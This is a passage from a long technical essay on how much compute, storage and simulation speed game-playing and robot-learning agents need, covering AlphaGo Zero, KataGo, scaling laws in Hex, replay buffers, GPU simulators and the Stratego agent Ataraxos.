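An earlier estimate on the same forum put AlphaStar at 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 12 times Lyzhov's figure. It covered an earlier version of the agent and assumed that 600 agents had each trained for 14 days. Lyzhov thought this assumption came from misreading DeepMind's description, in which older agents mostly served as fixed opponents for newer ones. The highest of the three estimates is 40 times the lowest. Depending on the estimate, AlphaStar either used much less compute than AlphaGo Zero or continued the rising trend.

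### Did the largest budgets keep doubling?

OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Carey pointed out that this growth couldn't last. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. The cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, even after allowing for cheaper chips. At that rate, within 3.5 to 4.5 years the largest experiment would have cost more than $20 billion, which was about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google at the time.

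Game-playing agents made the trend only somewhat steeper. From AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, compute rose by a factor of about 320,000, doubling every 3.3 months. Without DeepMind's Go programs, the largest of OpenAI's worked examples is Google's translation system of September 2016, at 79 petaflop/s-days. Ending the trend there gives a doubling every 3.5 months, but the 79 figure is uncertain because OpenAI multiplied its estimate by about 32 to allow for the larger dataset behind the production system. Ending instead with the early architecture search of November 2016, at 22 petaflop/s-days, gives a doubling every 4.2 months.

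In 2021 Lyzhov argued that the trend had ended around the time OpenAI published it. The compute used in the largest training run had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once in the next three years. GPT-3 used less than twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Staying on the trend would have required training a model with about 100 times GPT-3's compute, which Lyzhov estimated would cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion.

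The choice of endpoints explains part of the stall. AlphaGo Zero used far more compute than other systems of its time, so a trend that ends with it looks too steep, and one that starts with it looks too flat. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reduced this problem by collecting data on 123 notable systems. It found that compute doubled every 3.7 months from AlexNet to AlphaZero, close to OpenAI's estimate, and every 5.7 months over 2012 to 2022 as a whole.

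Sevilla and colleagues prefer to divide the models into two trends. In late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, companies began to train a few models with far more compute than usual. Compute for these large models then doubled about every 10 months, while compute for other systems kept doubling about every 6 months. Fitting a single trend to both groups makes the one-time jump in compute look like faster growth. The split depends on which models count as large, and Sevilla and colleagues say they aren't confident in that distinction.

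They found no consistent trend in compute for games alone. Their dataset has 13 game-playing systems, and the uncertainty range runs from no growth to more than tenfold growth a year. They point out that games differ so much that a single trend may not fit them all, and that nobody was steadily increasing budgets in this field as companies did for language models.

Growth at the frontier resumed with language models after the stall that Lyzhov noticed, though it never returned to the 3.4-month doubling time that OpenAI had reported. Epoch AI has estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in 2025. That is about 5.8 million petaflop/s-days, or 3,100 times as much as AlphaGo Zero used. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, so the compute used in these large runs doubled roughly every six months from GPT-3 to Grok 4.

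Money probably explains why game-playing agents are no longer among the largest training runs. Sevilla and colleagues quote rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3. The $35 million uses public cloud prices, and Carey thought the final run cost Google closer to $3 million. The game-playing agents brought publicity, but OpenAI could sell access to GPT-3.

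### The same strength for less compute

After a large laboratory showed that self-play could master Go, others looked for ways to do it with less compute. The clearest case is KataGo, an open Go program that Wu (2019) describes in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. It trained for 19 days on about 27 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero, had used 2,000 GPUs of the same type for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo was slightly stronger, winning 239 of 400 games when both programs ran 1,600 simulations per move.

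KataGo's changes mostly get more information out of each game. In AlphaZero, each game provides only one result to learn from, so learning to predict the winner takes many games. Learning good moves, however, takes long searches, which increase the compute needed for each game. Wu had KataGo run a long search on a random quarter of its moves and a short search on the rest, and train only on the positions with long searches. At first, the long searches used 600 simulations and the short ones 100, an average of 225 per move, compared with AlphaZero's 800.

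KataGo also predicts which player will own each point on the board at the end of the game. If it loses because it misjudged one corner, it learns that the mistake was in that corner rather than only that it lost.

Wu measured these contributions by removing one group of changes at a time in two-day training runs. The table shows how much training each change saved.

| Change | Training needed without it |
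|---|---|
| Long and short searches | 1.37 times |
| Forcing some searches of unlikely moves, then leaving them out of the training targets | 1.25 times |
| Summaries of the whole board inside the network | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Predicting ownership and the final score | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and rules for ending games | 1.55 times |

Together, these six changes reduce compute by a factor of about 9. The first four, which could work in many games, account for a factor of 3.6, and the two that rely on features of Go account for a factor of 2.6. The rest of the 50-fold reduction is harder to attribute. Wu suspects that several changes help more in longer runs, and that engineering differences also matter. KataGo also began with a small network that, by Wu's formula, needed about a 24th as much compute per evaluation as the final one.

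The factor of 50 depends on ELF being a fair baseline, but Facebook may not have trained it efficiently. Wu also estimates at least a tenfold reduction in compute relative to Leela Zero, a volunteer project that trained over several years. That comparison is less exact because Leela Zero used a network twice as deep and also learned from some of ELF's games. A tenfold to fiftyfold reduction seems well supported.

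People then used some of the compute they had saved to train for longer. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo beat ELF after 513 GPU-days, but that its later networks had trained for the equivalent of over 15,000 GPU-days, about 29 times as much. Those networks were stronger, but the extra compute had not removed every weakness. The same paper shows that an opponent trained specifically to exploit KataGo can beat it.

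OpenAI trained OpenAI Five over ten months while the game and the agent's design kept changing, and it carried the network over after each change instead of starting again. When the design was final, OpenAI trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch. Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, about a fifth of OpenAI Five's 770, and won over 98% of its games against the original agent.

Rerun measures the compute needed to repeat a result once somebody knows how to get it, which is also what a competitor with the published design would need. It doesn't show that OpenAI could have saved four-fifths of the compute at the start, because it relied on a design that OpenAI had arrived at during the ten months.

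Researchers have reduced the amount of experience agents need even more. In 2021 Ye, Liu and colleagues presented EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that passed the average human score on a set of 26 Atari games after 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play. MuZero scored much higher, but it used 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of play. In 2023 Schwarzer and colleagues presented an agent that reached about human level with the same two hours of experience and no search. Compute fell by much less than the 50,000-fold reduction in frames, because such agents store their experience and learn from each frame many more times.

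Methods that save compute in one game don't always save it in another. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) takes KataGo as its closest model for training a chess program with limited compute, but notes that the best way to divide compute between finishing more games and searching more positions may differ between Go and chess. It also draws on other ideas, such as stopping a search early when more simulations wouldn't help and starting training games from stored positions. Researchers have to test each idea again in a new game.

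### Harder games

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied how compute needs grow with the difficulty of a game. He used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces and try to connect opposite sides of the board, because changing the board size adjusts the difficulty. He trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying the size of the network and the length of training. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play about 700 million matches against each other. The training took about 500 GPU-hours on rented machines.

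Jones measured strength in Elo points, a scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each wins. He set perfect play at zero, so weaker players have negative ratings. For each board size he took the best rating that any agent had reached with a given amount of compute. Between a floor near random play and the ceiling at zero, the results fit a simple formula:

Elo ≈ 510 × log₁₀(training FLOP) − 430 × board size − 4,400.

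Ten times the compute therefore adds about 500 points, whatever the size of the board. Each extra row and column takes away 430 points, so keeping the same strength takes 10^(430/510), or about 7, times as much compute. By this formula, perfect play takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP on a 3×3 board and 1.6 × 10¹⁶ on a 9×9 board, over 100,000 times as much. (Even the larger figure is tiny next to AlphaZero's. An agent can get close to perfect 9×9 play in about three hours on one gaming GPU.)

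An agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time. Jones notes that a toy game gives the same result if each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. He suggests that agents may in effect collect strategies in proportion to their compute, with the better strategy winning, but he says the match may be a coincidence. The results differ slightly when the gap in compute is larger. With ten times the compute, the toy player wins 91% of games, while the agent's 500-point Elo advantage implies about 95%.

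*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found scaling in Connect Four and Pentago similar to the logarithmic pattern in Hex. Their curves also give the best network size for a given amount of compute, so a developer can use small runs to plan a large one. Jones similarly found that a formula fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger ones, and that its error shrank quickly as he added more board sizes. A small group can therefore study how a method scales without paying for the largest run, though it can't get the strongest agent that way.

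Jones also tested how far search during play can replace training. His agents normally ran 64 simulations per move, and he varied this from 1 to 512 on the 9×9 board. For every tenfold increase in training compute, an agent could reach the same strength with about 15 times less search. He had expected improving play through search to take much less compute than improving it through training, since search only has to solve the position on the board, while training has to cover every position that might come up.

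Whether more training or more search is better depends on how much the agent will play. Suppose training takes T units of compute and each move then takes 15 units of search. Training with ten times the compute adds 9T units and saves 14 units on every move, so it uses less compute overall after 9T/14 moves. This resembles the break-even rule for architecture search. An organisation that will use the agent a great deal saves compute by training more, while someone who wants a few strong games can train less and search more.

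### Three different curves

The trend in compute for game-playing agents depends on what is measured. The largest amount used to train an agent rose steeply until 2017, when DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, and then roughly levelled off, while language models came to use more. The amount needed for a fixed result fell. In Go, it fell by a factor of between ten and fifty within about two years, though this estimate comes from a few programs and depends on how efficient the earlier ones were. Harder games need more compute, and in Hex the amount needed rises exponentially with the size of the board. If a developer's compute grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's total AI capacity has since 2022, the developer could reach perfect play on a board one size larger about every 20 months.

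Jones's formula is also relevant to the conjecture about a growing lead. In Hex, a laboratory that keeps ten times its rival's compute stays about 500 Elo points ahead, however much compute the two start with, until both approach perfect play and the gap closes. For its lead to grow, its share of the compute would have to grow, or it would need better methods that the rival lacks. If Elo rose with compute at the same rate in Go, a laboratory that kept a 50-fold compute saving secret would add about 850 points to its lead. KataGo made a saving of that size, but Wu published its method, code and trained networks.

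Automated search contributed little to these systems. DeepMind did use an automatic method, Bayesian optimisation, to tune AlphaGo Zero's search settings, and Silver and colleagues reused those settings for all of AlphaZero's games. People designed KataGo's improvements and the final version of OpenAI Five. OpenAI Five's training run was so large that separate experiments to test hyperparameter changes were impractical, so Berner and colleagues tried many of the changes on the main run and left some large design choices untested.

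## What game-playing agents must store

AlphaZero's 21 million training games of Go contain about four billion positions. If agents had to keep all their experience, storage could be a barrier to small groups, as compute is. In practice, agents' storage needs have grown far more slowly than their compute needs, and a university or a keen amateur can afford enough storage for most agents.

### Four kinds of storage

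Training needs working memory on the chip for the network, the calculations in progress and sometimes the simulator. The amount depends on the network's size and on how many examples or games the chip handles at once, so a run ten times as long needs no more working memory. Many agents also store past experience in a replay buffer. Its capacity is usually fixed, and once it is full, each new item replaces the oldest.

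Saved copies of the agent and archives of recorded games can both grow for as long as training continues. Developers save copies to resume training after a crash or to let the agent play against its earlier versions, and they can delete copies they no longer need. *Dopamine* (2018) describes Google software for reinforcement learning research that keeps only the last few copies.

### DQN's buffer

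DQN shrinks each frame of the game to 84 by 84 grey pixels of one byte each, or 7,056 bytes. Its buffer holds the last million frames, which take about 7.1 GB. The whole training run lasted 50 million frames, or around 38 days of play (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Acceleration for Deep Reinforcement Learning using Parallel and Distributed Computing*), so the buffer holds the last 2% of the run, about 18 hours. Keeping every frame would take 353 GB, which still fits on an ordinary disk.

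A simple program can need much more memory. DQN combines the last four frames into a state because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. To learn from an action, it needs the states before and after it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, gives a short example of a buffer that stores both states separately. This takes eight frames per action, although only one is new, so a million actions take about 56 GB. Storing each pixel as a four-byte number would raise the total to 226 GB, so the tutorial recommends one-byte pixels.

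Grossman and Plancher (2023), in *Differentially Encoded Observation Spaces for Perceptive Reinforcement Learning*, measured the buffers of several agents. QR-DQN, a descendant of DQN, used 2,694 MB, the size of 100,000 four-frame states. They then stored each frame only once, and for three out of every four frames recorded only the pixels that had changed. This cut the average to 273 MB without losing any information, but training ran 29% slower.

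The savings mattered more for DrQ-v2, which learns to control simulated robots from images. Its buffer took 63.6 GB, and by default the program kept it on disk. Storing each frame once reduced it to 7.1 GB, small enough to hold in memory, and training ran up to 32% faster. (The sizes suggest that a factor of three came from switching from colour to grey images, which does discard information.)

### What an agent gains by keeping more

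PPO used only 27.6 MB in the same tests, enough for about 1,000 four-frame states. It evaluates the agent's current behaviour by the rewards that behaviour earns. Experience collected before the agent changed reflects different behaviour, so PPO trains on each batch a few times and then discards it.

DQN can learn from older experience because it learns off-policy, meaning that it estimates the value of an action regardless of why the agent took it. It updates its network after every four steps using 32 stored transitions, so it uses each transition about eight times on average. A large buffer mixes recent and older situations, which helps the network retain what it has learned, and it preserves rare successes in games where rewards are hard to find. But old experience can mislead an agent if the task changes, as it did when the controls in Catch were reversed.

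*Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi and Du, 2026) reports that buffers of a million transitions are still standard, and tests whether agents need that many. The obvious way to shrink a buffer is to keep a sample of separate transitions. But if the sample includes a transition from A to B and none that starts at B, the agent learns the value of A from its estimate for B, and nothing corrects that estimate if it is wrong. When Panahi and colleagues cut a set of 1,000 transitions to about 100 in this way, the agent's estimates diverged.

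Their method instead merges several steps into one longer transition and starts the next transition where that one ends, so the agent also updates its estimate for every endpoint. The merged steps come from older, usually weaker versions of the agent, so the method gives more weight to outcomes that beat the current estimate. It matched a full-sized buffer in a pinball simulation and across twelve Atari games while storing 10 to 50 times fewer transitions.

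Memory use can fall by a smaller factor than the number of transitions. States ten steps apart share no frames, so each needs four of its own. A tenfold cut in transitions could therefore reduce DQN's 7.1 GB only to about 2.8 GB.

### Windows and archives in Go and chess

AlphaGo Zero trained on positions from its most recent 500,000 games, according to DeepMind's 2017 paper in *Nature*. At about 200 moves per game, that is 100 million positions. Each needs about 90 bytes for the board and 724 bytes (two per possible move) for the search results that the network learns to predict. Storing these positions would take about 80 GB. The longest training run played 29 million games, and keeping all of them in this form would take a little under 5 TB.

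KataGo's window grows during training, but more slowly than the total amount of data. Wu gives its size as

N_window = c × (1 + β × ((N_total / c)^α − 1) / α),

where N_total is the number of positions recorded so far, c is 250,000, α is 0.75 and β is 0.4. Because α is less than 1, the window becomes a smaller and smaller share of the total.

The table applies this formula to two of KataGo's runs, on the assumption that the later run kept the earlier one's settings. The sizes are estimates based on Wu's description of the network's inputs and targets. The inputs for a full-sized board take about 850 bytes, and the targets take about 1,800 if each possible move takes two bytes and each point's owner takes one.

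| Stage of training | All positions | Window | Window as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 run, after 18 hours | 23 million (61 GB) | 4 million (11 GB) | 18% |
| 2019 run, after 19 days | 241 million (640 GB) | 23 million (62 GB) | 10% |
| 2020 run, after 157 days | 1.23 billion (3.3 TB) | 78 million (210 GB) | 6% |

The KataGo project has kept and published the data from all its main runs. Since November 2020, volunteers have added 5.4 billion positions from 106 million games, according to the website of KataGo's public run. The site doesn't list their size in bytes, but at the same number of bytes per position they would take about 14 TB before compression.

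Leela Chess Zero, a chess project also run by volunteers, trained its first high-quality networks on about 52 million games, according to its *lc0 training* (2018). *stoofvlees data*, a collection that accompanies a 2025 article by the chess programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto, includes seven months of the project's data from 2024. Each month takes up 72 to 176 GB, even though the collection includes only some of the positions.

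An archive of games is much smaller if it stores only the moves instead of the network inputs for every position. Lichess, a free chess site, stores 411,039 games of a chess variant in 89 MB after compression, or about 217 bytes per game. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes a set of 1.35 million games played by ELF OpenGo, with 302 million positions. The moves would take about 0.6 GB at two bytes each, while the paper's network inputs for every position would take about 290 GB even at one bit per value.

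A program can rebuild positions from the moves with very little compute, but it can't recover the search results without repeating the searches. Projects such as KataGo store the results because recomputing them would take far more resources than storing them.

### Saved opponents and human recordings

An agent that trains only against its latest version can forget how to beat strategies it has stopped using. AlphaStar's training therefore saved older agents as opponents. According to DeepMind's 2019 paper, training produced almost 900 agents over 44 days, each with 139 million weights. Storing all of these agents at four bytes per weight would take about 500 GB, or 200 GB if DeepMind kept only the 55 million weights that an agent needs to play.

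KataGo's public run has produced 958 networks. According to Wu, the largest network in the 2019 run has about 24 million weights, or 94 MB. Even if every later network were four times as large, all 958 would fit in about 360 GB.

The amount of recorded human play depends on how much people have played, so it doesn't grow with the length of training. AlphaStar started by imitating players in 971,000 StarCraft II replays. A replay stores the players' commands instead of pictures, and the game can regenerate the rest. At an assumed 100 kB each, the whole set would take about 100 GB.

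Video takes much more space. In 2022 OpenAI trained a Minecraft agent on about 70,000 hours of video from the internet. At 20 frames a second and the agent's resolution of 128 by 128 pixels, that video would take about 250 TB uncompressed, or about 30 TB compressed to one megabit a second. But a Minecraft agent doesn't necessarily need such recordings. DreamerV3, which trains largely inside a simulator it has learned, collected diamonds without any human examples. Panahi and colleagues list it among the methods that use the usual buffer of a million.

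### When the simulator runs on the GPU

Chip memory limited some researchers even before simulators moved onto GPUs. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) used a graphics card with 1.5 GB of memory, so it had to shrink the buffer from a million items to about 100,000.

Fast simulators make memory a limit again, at a larger scale. When thousands of simulated robots run on one GPU, moving their experience to the computer's main memory and back slows training. In *Parallel Q-Learning*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) therefore kept the replay buffer on the GPU whenever it fitted. With 10,000 robots, a buffer of a million transitions is overwritten every 100 steps, so it holds very little history. A buffer 100 times larger would have needed too much memory.

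Li and colleagues found that a much larger buffer was unnecessary. They tried capacities of 1, 5, 10 and 20 million. The smallest gave slightly worse final results, while the other three ended at about the same level. The two smallest buffers sped up early learning. Li and colleagues suggest that thousands of robots produce varied experience within a few steps, so the agent needs less old data.

The memory needed depends more on the kind of observation than on the number of robots. Grossman and Plancher report that the joint readings of a simulated four-legged robot take 224 bytes. Storing five million transitions, with one reading before each action and one after, takes about 2.2 GB. Li and colleagues mostly used GPUs with 24 GB of memory, which must also hold the networks and the simulator. Five million greyscale images the size of DQN's would take 35 GB, too much for these GPUs.

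### Storage compared with compute

The 2013 DQN had a replay buffer of a million frames. AlphaGo Zero used about 70 million times as much training compute, but its replay window, at roughly 80 GB, was only about 11 times as large as DQN's buffer. The extra compute mostly went into choosing each move. A search with hundreds of network evaluations still produces one position and one set of visit counts, which take under a kilobyte however large the network is.

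KataGo's records show the same pattern within one project. The 2019 run took 513 GPU-days. The hardware figures for the 2020 run in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* add up to about 6,730 GPU-days on the same type of GPU, 13 times as many. According to KataGo's project page, the number of recorded positions rose only fivefold. Each position therefore took about 2.6 times as much GPU time in the later run, which used larger networks and longer searches.

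Compute also costs far more than storage. *Adversarial Policies* reports that a later KataGo network was trained on 2.9 billion positions. The network took over 15,000 GPU-days, which would cost over $720,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. The positions would take up about 8 TB, which would cost about $1,900 a year to store at an assumed $20 per terabyte per month.

Disk space therefore doesn't seem to have limited any of these agents. Even the Minecraft videos, the largest collection here, would cost about $600 a month to store at the same price, while OpenAI trained its main model on them with 720 GPUs for nine days. Fast memory has been a limit, mainly for people with a single graphics card, who could often get around it by storing frames more carefully or accepting a smaller buffer.

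For the conjecture about a growing lead, access to an archive matters more than being able to afford its storage. An archive of search results saves other people from repeating the searches. Volunteers took almost six years to generate 14 TB of data, which takes about 31 hours to download at a gigabit per second. In March 2026, KataGo released a strong new network that an outside contributor had trained mostly on its public data. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) reports that other chess programs, including Stockfish, one of the strongest, were also using Leela's games. If a large laboratory keeps its archive private, competitors have to pay to run the searches again.

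## Fast simulators: training in minutes instead of days

A team that can't get someone else's recorded experience has to generate its own. Generating experience has become much faster for many tasks since 2018, because researchers have moved the simulator from CPUs to the GPU that trains the network. In 2021 a simulated four-legged robot learned to climb stairs in under 20 minutes on one GPU. Earlier projects on walking over rough ground had reported 12 to 120 hours of training.

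### Simulating on CPUs, learning on GPUs

In the older arrangement, CPUs run the simulator and a GPU runs the neural network. At every step, the CPU works out what the agent observes and copies it to the GPU, the network picks an action, and the GPU copies it back. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) reports that this copying can take up to 50 times as long as the GPU's own calculation. Each CPU core also handles only a few simulators, so simulating hundreds of robots usually required a cluster. Liu and colleagues note that machines in a cluster work at different speeds, so some send in updates that they calculated for an outdated version of the network.

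Stooke and Abbeel (2018), in *Accelerated Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, optimized the older arrangement. They ran several Atari games on each CPU core and sent all the screens to the GPU together. They split the games into two groups, so that the GPU could choose actions for one group while the CPUs advanced the other, and neither was idle for long. On a server with 8 GPUs and 40 CPU cores, a PPO agent mastered Pong in 4 minutes. Some training runs with DQN variants fell from 10 days to under 2 hours.

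Part of that speed came from using more hardware, so people with a big server got results sooner but used more GPU time in total. A2C, one of the algorithms they tested, took 3.8 hours to get through 50 million steps on one GPU and 35 minutes on all eight, so it finished 6.4 times sooner but used about a quarter more GPU time. DQN finished 3.2 times sooner on eight GPUs but used two and a half times as much GPU time.

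*GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Makoviychuk and colleagues, 2018) moved the physics onto the GPU and put hundreds of humanoids into a single simulation, so the GPU could calculate all their movements at once. With one GPU and one CPU core, a humanoid learned to run in under 20 minutes. Earlier teams had taught humanoids to walk in 10 minutes with 1,440 CPU cores, and in 3.7 minutes with more than 8,000.

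Those results aren't strictly comparable, because Liang and colleagues used a humanoid with more joints, different physics and different rewards. One of the earlier projects also greatly reduced the compute needed without any GPU, by using a simpler learning algorithm. It took 21 minutes on 48 cores, or about 17 core-hours, compared with 240 core-hours for the run on 1,440 cores.

Simulation throughput levelled off at about 60,000 environment steps per second once there were 750 humanoids on the GPU. That figure covers only the physics and excludes the time spent calculating rewards and passing observations and actions back and forth.

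### Four thousand robots on one GPU

Rudin and colleagues removed almost all of the copying by using Isaac Gym, an Nvidia simulator that keeps the physics, rewards, network and learning on the same GPU. In their main experiment, they trained 4,096 simulated copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog, to walk over slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles.

In each round, every robot takes 24 steps, or about half a second of simulated time. PPO uses the resulting 98,304 steps to update the one network that controls all the robots. Training takes 1,500 rounds, which add up to 147 million steps or 34 days of walking, although each robot walks for only 12 minutes. On one workstation GPU, the training took less than 20 minutes. Learning to walk on flat ground took less than four.

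The robots practise on terrain of varying difficulty. A robot that crosses its patch of ground starts next time on a harder one, with higher steps or a steeper slope, and a robot that covers less than half the distance it should have moves to an easier one. With thousands of robots, their positions alone show how well the network performs at each level of difficulty.

To prepare the network for a real robot, Rudin and colleagues varied the friction of the ground, added noise to the sensor readings and pushed the robots at random. The real ANYmal then walked up and down stairs and over obstacles without further training. It was less reliable than in simulation, mainly because it built its map of the ground from imperfect laser scans, so the researchers limited its speed to 0.6 metres a second.

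Going from 120 hours to 20 minutes would be a 360-fold speed-up, but the robots did not perform equally well. Rudin and colleagues describe the 120-hour system as outstandingly robust, even in bad conditions, and say they were not aiming for the best possible performance. The 12-hour system isn't a fair comparison either, because it walked without any view of the terrain. A speed-up of between ten and a few hundred times seems safe to claim for this task.

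### How much a faster simulator can help

Suppose that simulation takes a share f of the training time, and that somebody makes it k times faster while everything else stays the same. Training then becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

times faster. (Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.) The table gives some values.

| Share of time spent on simulation | Simulator 10 times faster | Simulator 100 times faster | Simulation takes no time |
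|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 4% | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

Walking robots are near the top of the table because their networks are small, while the physics of thousands of feet hitting the ground is hard to calculate. Rudin and colleagues found that simulation was the slowest part of each step, even on the GPU.

A faster simulator helps little with board games. AlphaZero evaluated a large network up to 800 times for each move, so updating the board took a negligible share of the compute. OpenAI Five had more to gain. About 30% of its budget went on the processors that ran Dota 2, so a free simulator would have cut the total cost by at most about 30%.

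Simulation's share of training time also falls as networks grow. Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) built fast simulators for several games and found that, with a network of 200 million parameters, simulation took less than 4% of the training time, so speeding up those simulators further would save almost no time. Large language models have hundreds or thousands of times as many parameters, so a faster simulator would do little to speed up their training unless the simulated task were very slow, such as running a large piece of software.

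### More robots don't mean fewer updates

The learning algorithm also limits training speed. PPO collects each batch with the latest version of the network, so the updates have to happen one after another. Adding robots fills each batch sooner but doesn't shorten the update that follows.

Using more robots to fill a batch faster also has a limit. Rudin and colleagues found that PPO needs about 25 consecutive steps from each robot, because it evaluates an action partly by what happens afterwards. A batch of 98,304 steps therefore has room for about 3,900 robots, close to the number they used. When they used far more robots with the same batch size, the robots walked much worse.

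Larger batches allow more robots and make each update more accurate, but the gains shrink as the additional experience gets repetitive. The best-performing network in these tests came from 20,000 robots and a million steps per batch, and it took much longer to train. Stooke and Abbeel found a similar limit on Atari. They trained DQN as well with batches of 512 as with the usual 32, but with larger batches they struggled to find a learning rate that suited all their test games.

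A laboratory with 1,000 GPUs can train 1,000 versions of ANYmal in 20 minutes, each with different settings, but it can't train one version in a second. Training 1,000 versions is only useful if the laboratory has 1,000 settings worth trying.

### Humanoids and a moon yard

Humanoids are harder to train than four-legged robots because they have more joints and fall over more easily. According to *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025), adding rough ground, pushes and varied physics had raised humanoid training time back up to several hours. The paper's method cut this to 15 minutes on a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card.

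This saving came from the learning algorithm. Seo and colleagues ran PPO on the same simulator and GPU, and it learned much more slowly than their own algorithms, FastSAC and FastTD3. Those algorithms learn off-policy, so they can store experience and reuse it, as DQN does. Reuse matters most when simulation is slow, and Seo and colleagues found that simulation was still a bottleneck on rough ground. More updates per simulated step usually made training faster.

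They also taught a humanoid to copy recorded human movements, using four GPUs and 16,384 simulated robots. A real Unitree G1 then danced for more than two minutes. *FastDSAC* (2026) describes another algorithm of this type. Its networks controlled a real G1 as it walked backwards and performed a sequence of squatting, carrying and walking.

High scores in simulation don't guarantee a usable robot. *FastTD3* (2025), an earlier paper on one of these algorithms, reports that a G1 trained with rewards people had tuned for PPO learned to walk with abrupt arm movements that made the gait unfit for a real machine. The researchers had to use different rewards for the robots they deployed. Comparing algorithms by how fast their scores rise can hide the work of changing the rewards.

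Such experiments now need very little equipment. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot on another gaming card, an RTX 4070 Ti. They ran 8,192 simulated robots for 250 million steps in about 11 minutes, spending 3 minutes compiling the code and 8 training. The speed-up rule applies to the whole job, so it would still take nearly four minutes on a GPU ten times as fast at training, because compiling would take as long as before.

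Naik and colleagues used the speed to find out which variations in the simulator help a real robot. They trained one network with varied friction and one without, then had the robot walk across a wet vinyl sheet ten times with each. The robot fell while walking forward in three trials with the network trained without varied friction, and in none with the other. They also tested three networks on the side of a slope, at an indoor site that imitates the surface of the moon. The robot fell in nine of ten trials with the network trained without any variation. With the network trained on slopes, it either crossed or stopped halfway, perhaps because the network had learned that standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

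These real trials took people's time, which faster simulation doesn't reduce. Seo and colleagues describe robot development as a cycle in which researchers train a network, try it on the robot, see what goes wrong, correct the simulator and train again. Suppose a cycle takes 120 hours of training and 48 hours of testing and repairs (an invented figure). Cutting the training to 20 minutes makes training 360 times faster but the whole cycle only about 3.5 times faster, because testing and repairs still take 48 hours.

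### Stratego for less than $8,000

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns what an opposing piece is only when it fights one of their own. In 2022 DeepMind published DeepNash, an agent that played it well but did not beat the best humans. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a later agent, Ataraxos, built mostly at universities. Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1.

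| | DeepNash | Ataraxos | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU v3 nodes for 2–3 months | 16 H100s for a week, and 4 for four days | – |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | Under $8,000 | About 500 times |
| Training games | 5.5 billion | 163 million | 34 times |
| Training examples | 5–10 trillion | 50 billion | 100–200 times |

One of DeepNash's developers gave its training time from memory, so the cost is approximate. The two agents have never played each other because DeepNash's code no longer works, according to what DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues.

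Ataraxos has a fast simulator, which runs on the GPU and is designed to make about 10 million board updates a second. Most of the 500-fold saving came from other causes, though. Ataraxos needed 34 times fewer games, so the saving per game must have been about 15-fold (500/34).

The 34 comes from better learning. In games with hidden information, an agent that trains against itself can keep cycling through the same strategies, as players of rock-paper-scissors would if each always switched to whatever beat the last move. Ataraxos counters this by pulling its strategy towards random play. The pull and the updates both start large and shrink during training. Sokota and colleagues regard this pairing as the main innovation.

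Newer chips probably explain much of the factor of 15. In the comparison, a TPU cost about $2 an hour and an H100 up to $2.60. An H100's peak speed is about eight times that of a TPU v3 chip, so it does about six times as much calculation per dollar, if each "node" was one chip. Ataraxos also trains only on moves that turned out much better or much worse than expected, which made each round of training about 2.5 times faster. These two factors multiply to 15, but the estimate is too rough to show that the simulator contributed nothing, since chips seldom reach their peak speed and the two agents' networks may have needed different amounts of computation.

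Comparing the simulator with a slower one gives a better estimate of its share. The main training run simulated 208 billion steps. If each GPU reached 10 million steps a second, this took about 6 of the run's 2,688 GPU-hours. A simulator 100 times slower would have taken about 580 GPU-hours, increasing the run's total by a fifth. One 1,000 times slower would have taken about 5,800 and roughly tripled the total. The fast simulator therefore reduced the GPU-hours needed by a factor of between about 1.2 and 3, depending on how ​slow the alternative was. This is far less than the factor of 34 from needing fewer games.

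The simulator also lets Ataraxos avoid storing the network's bulky inputs for every position, by rebuilding them from the game's recent history when they are needed. Sokota and colleagues say the simulator made the project feasible on modest university hardware.

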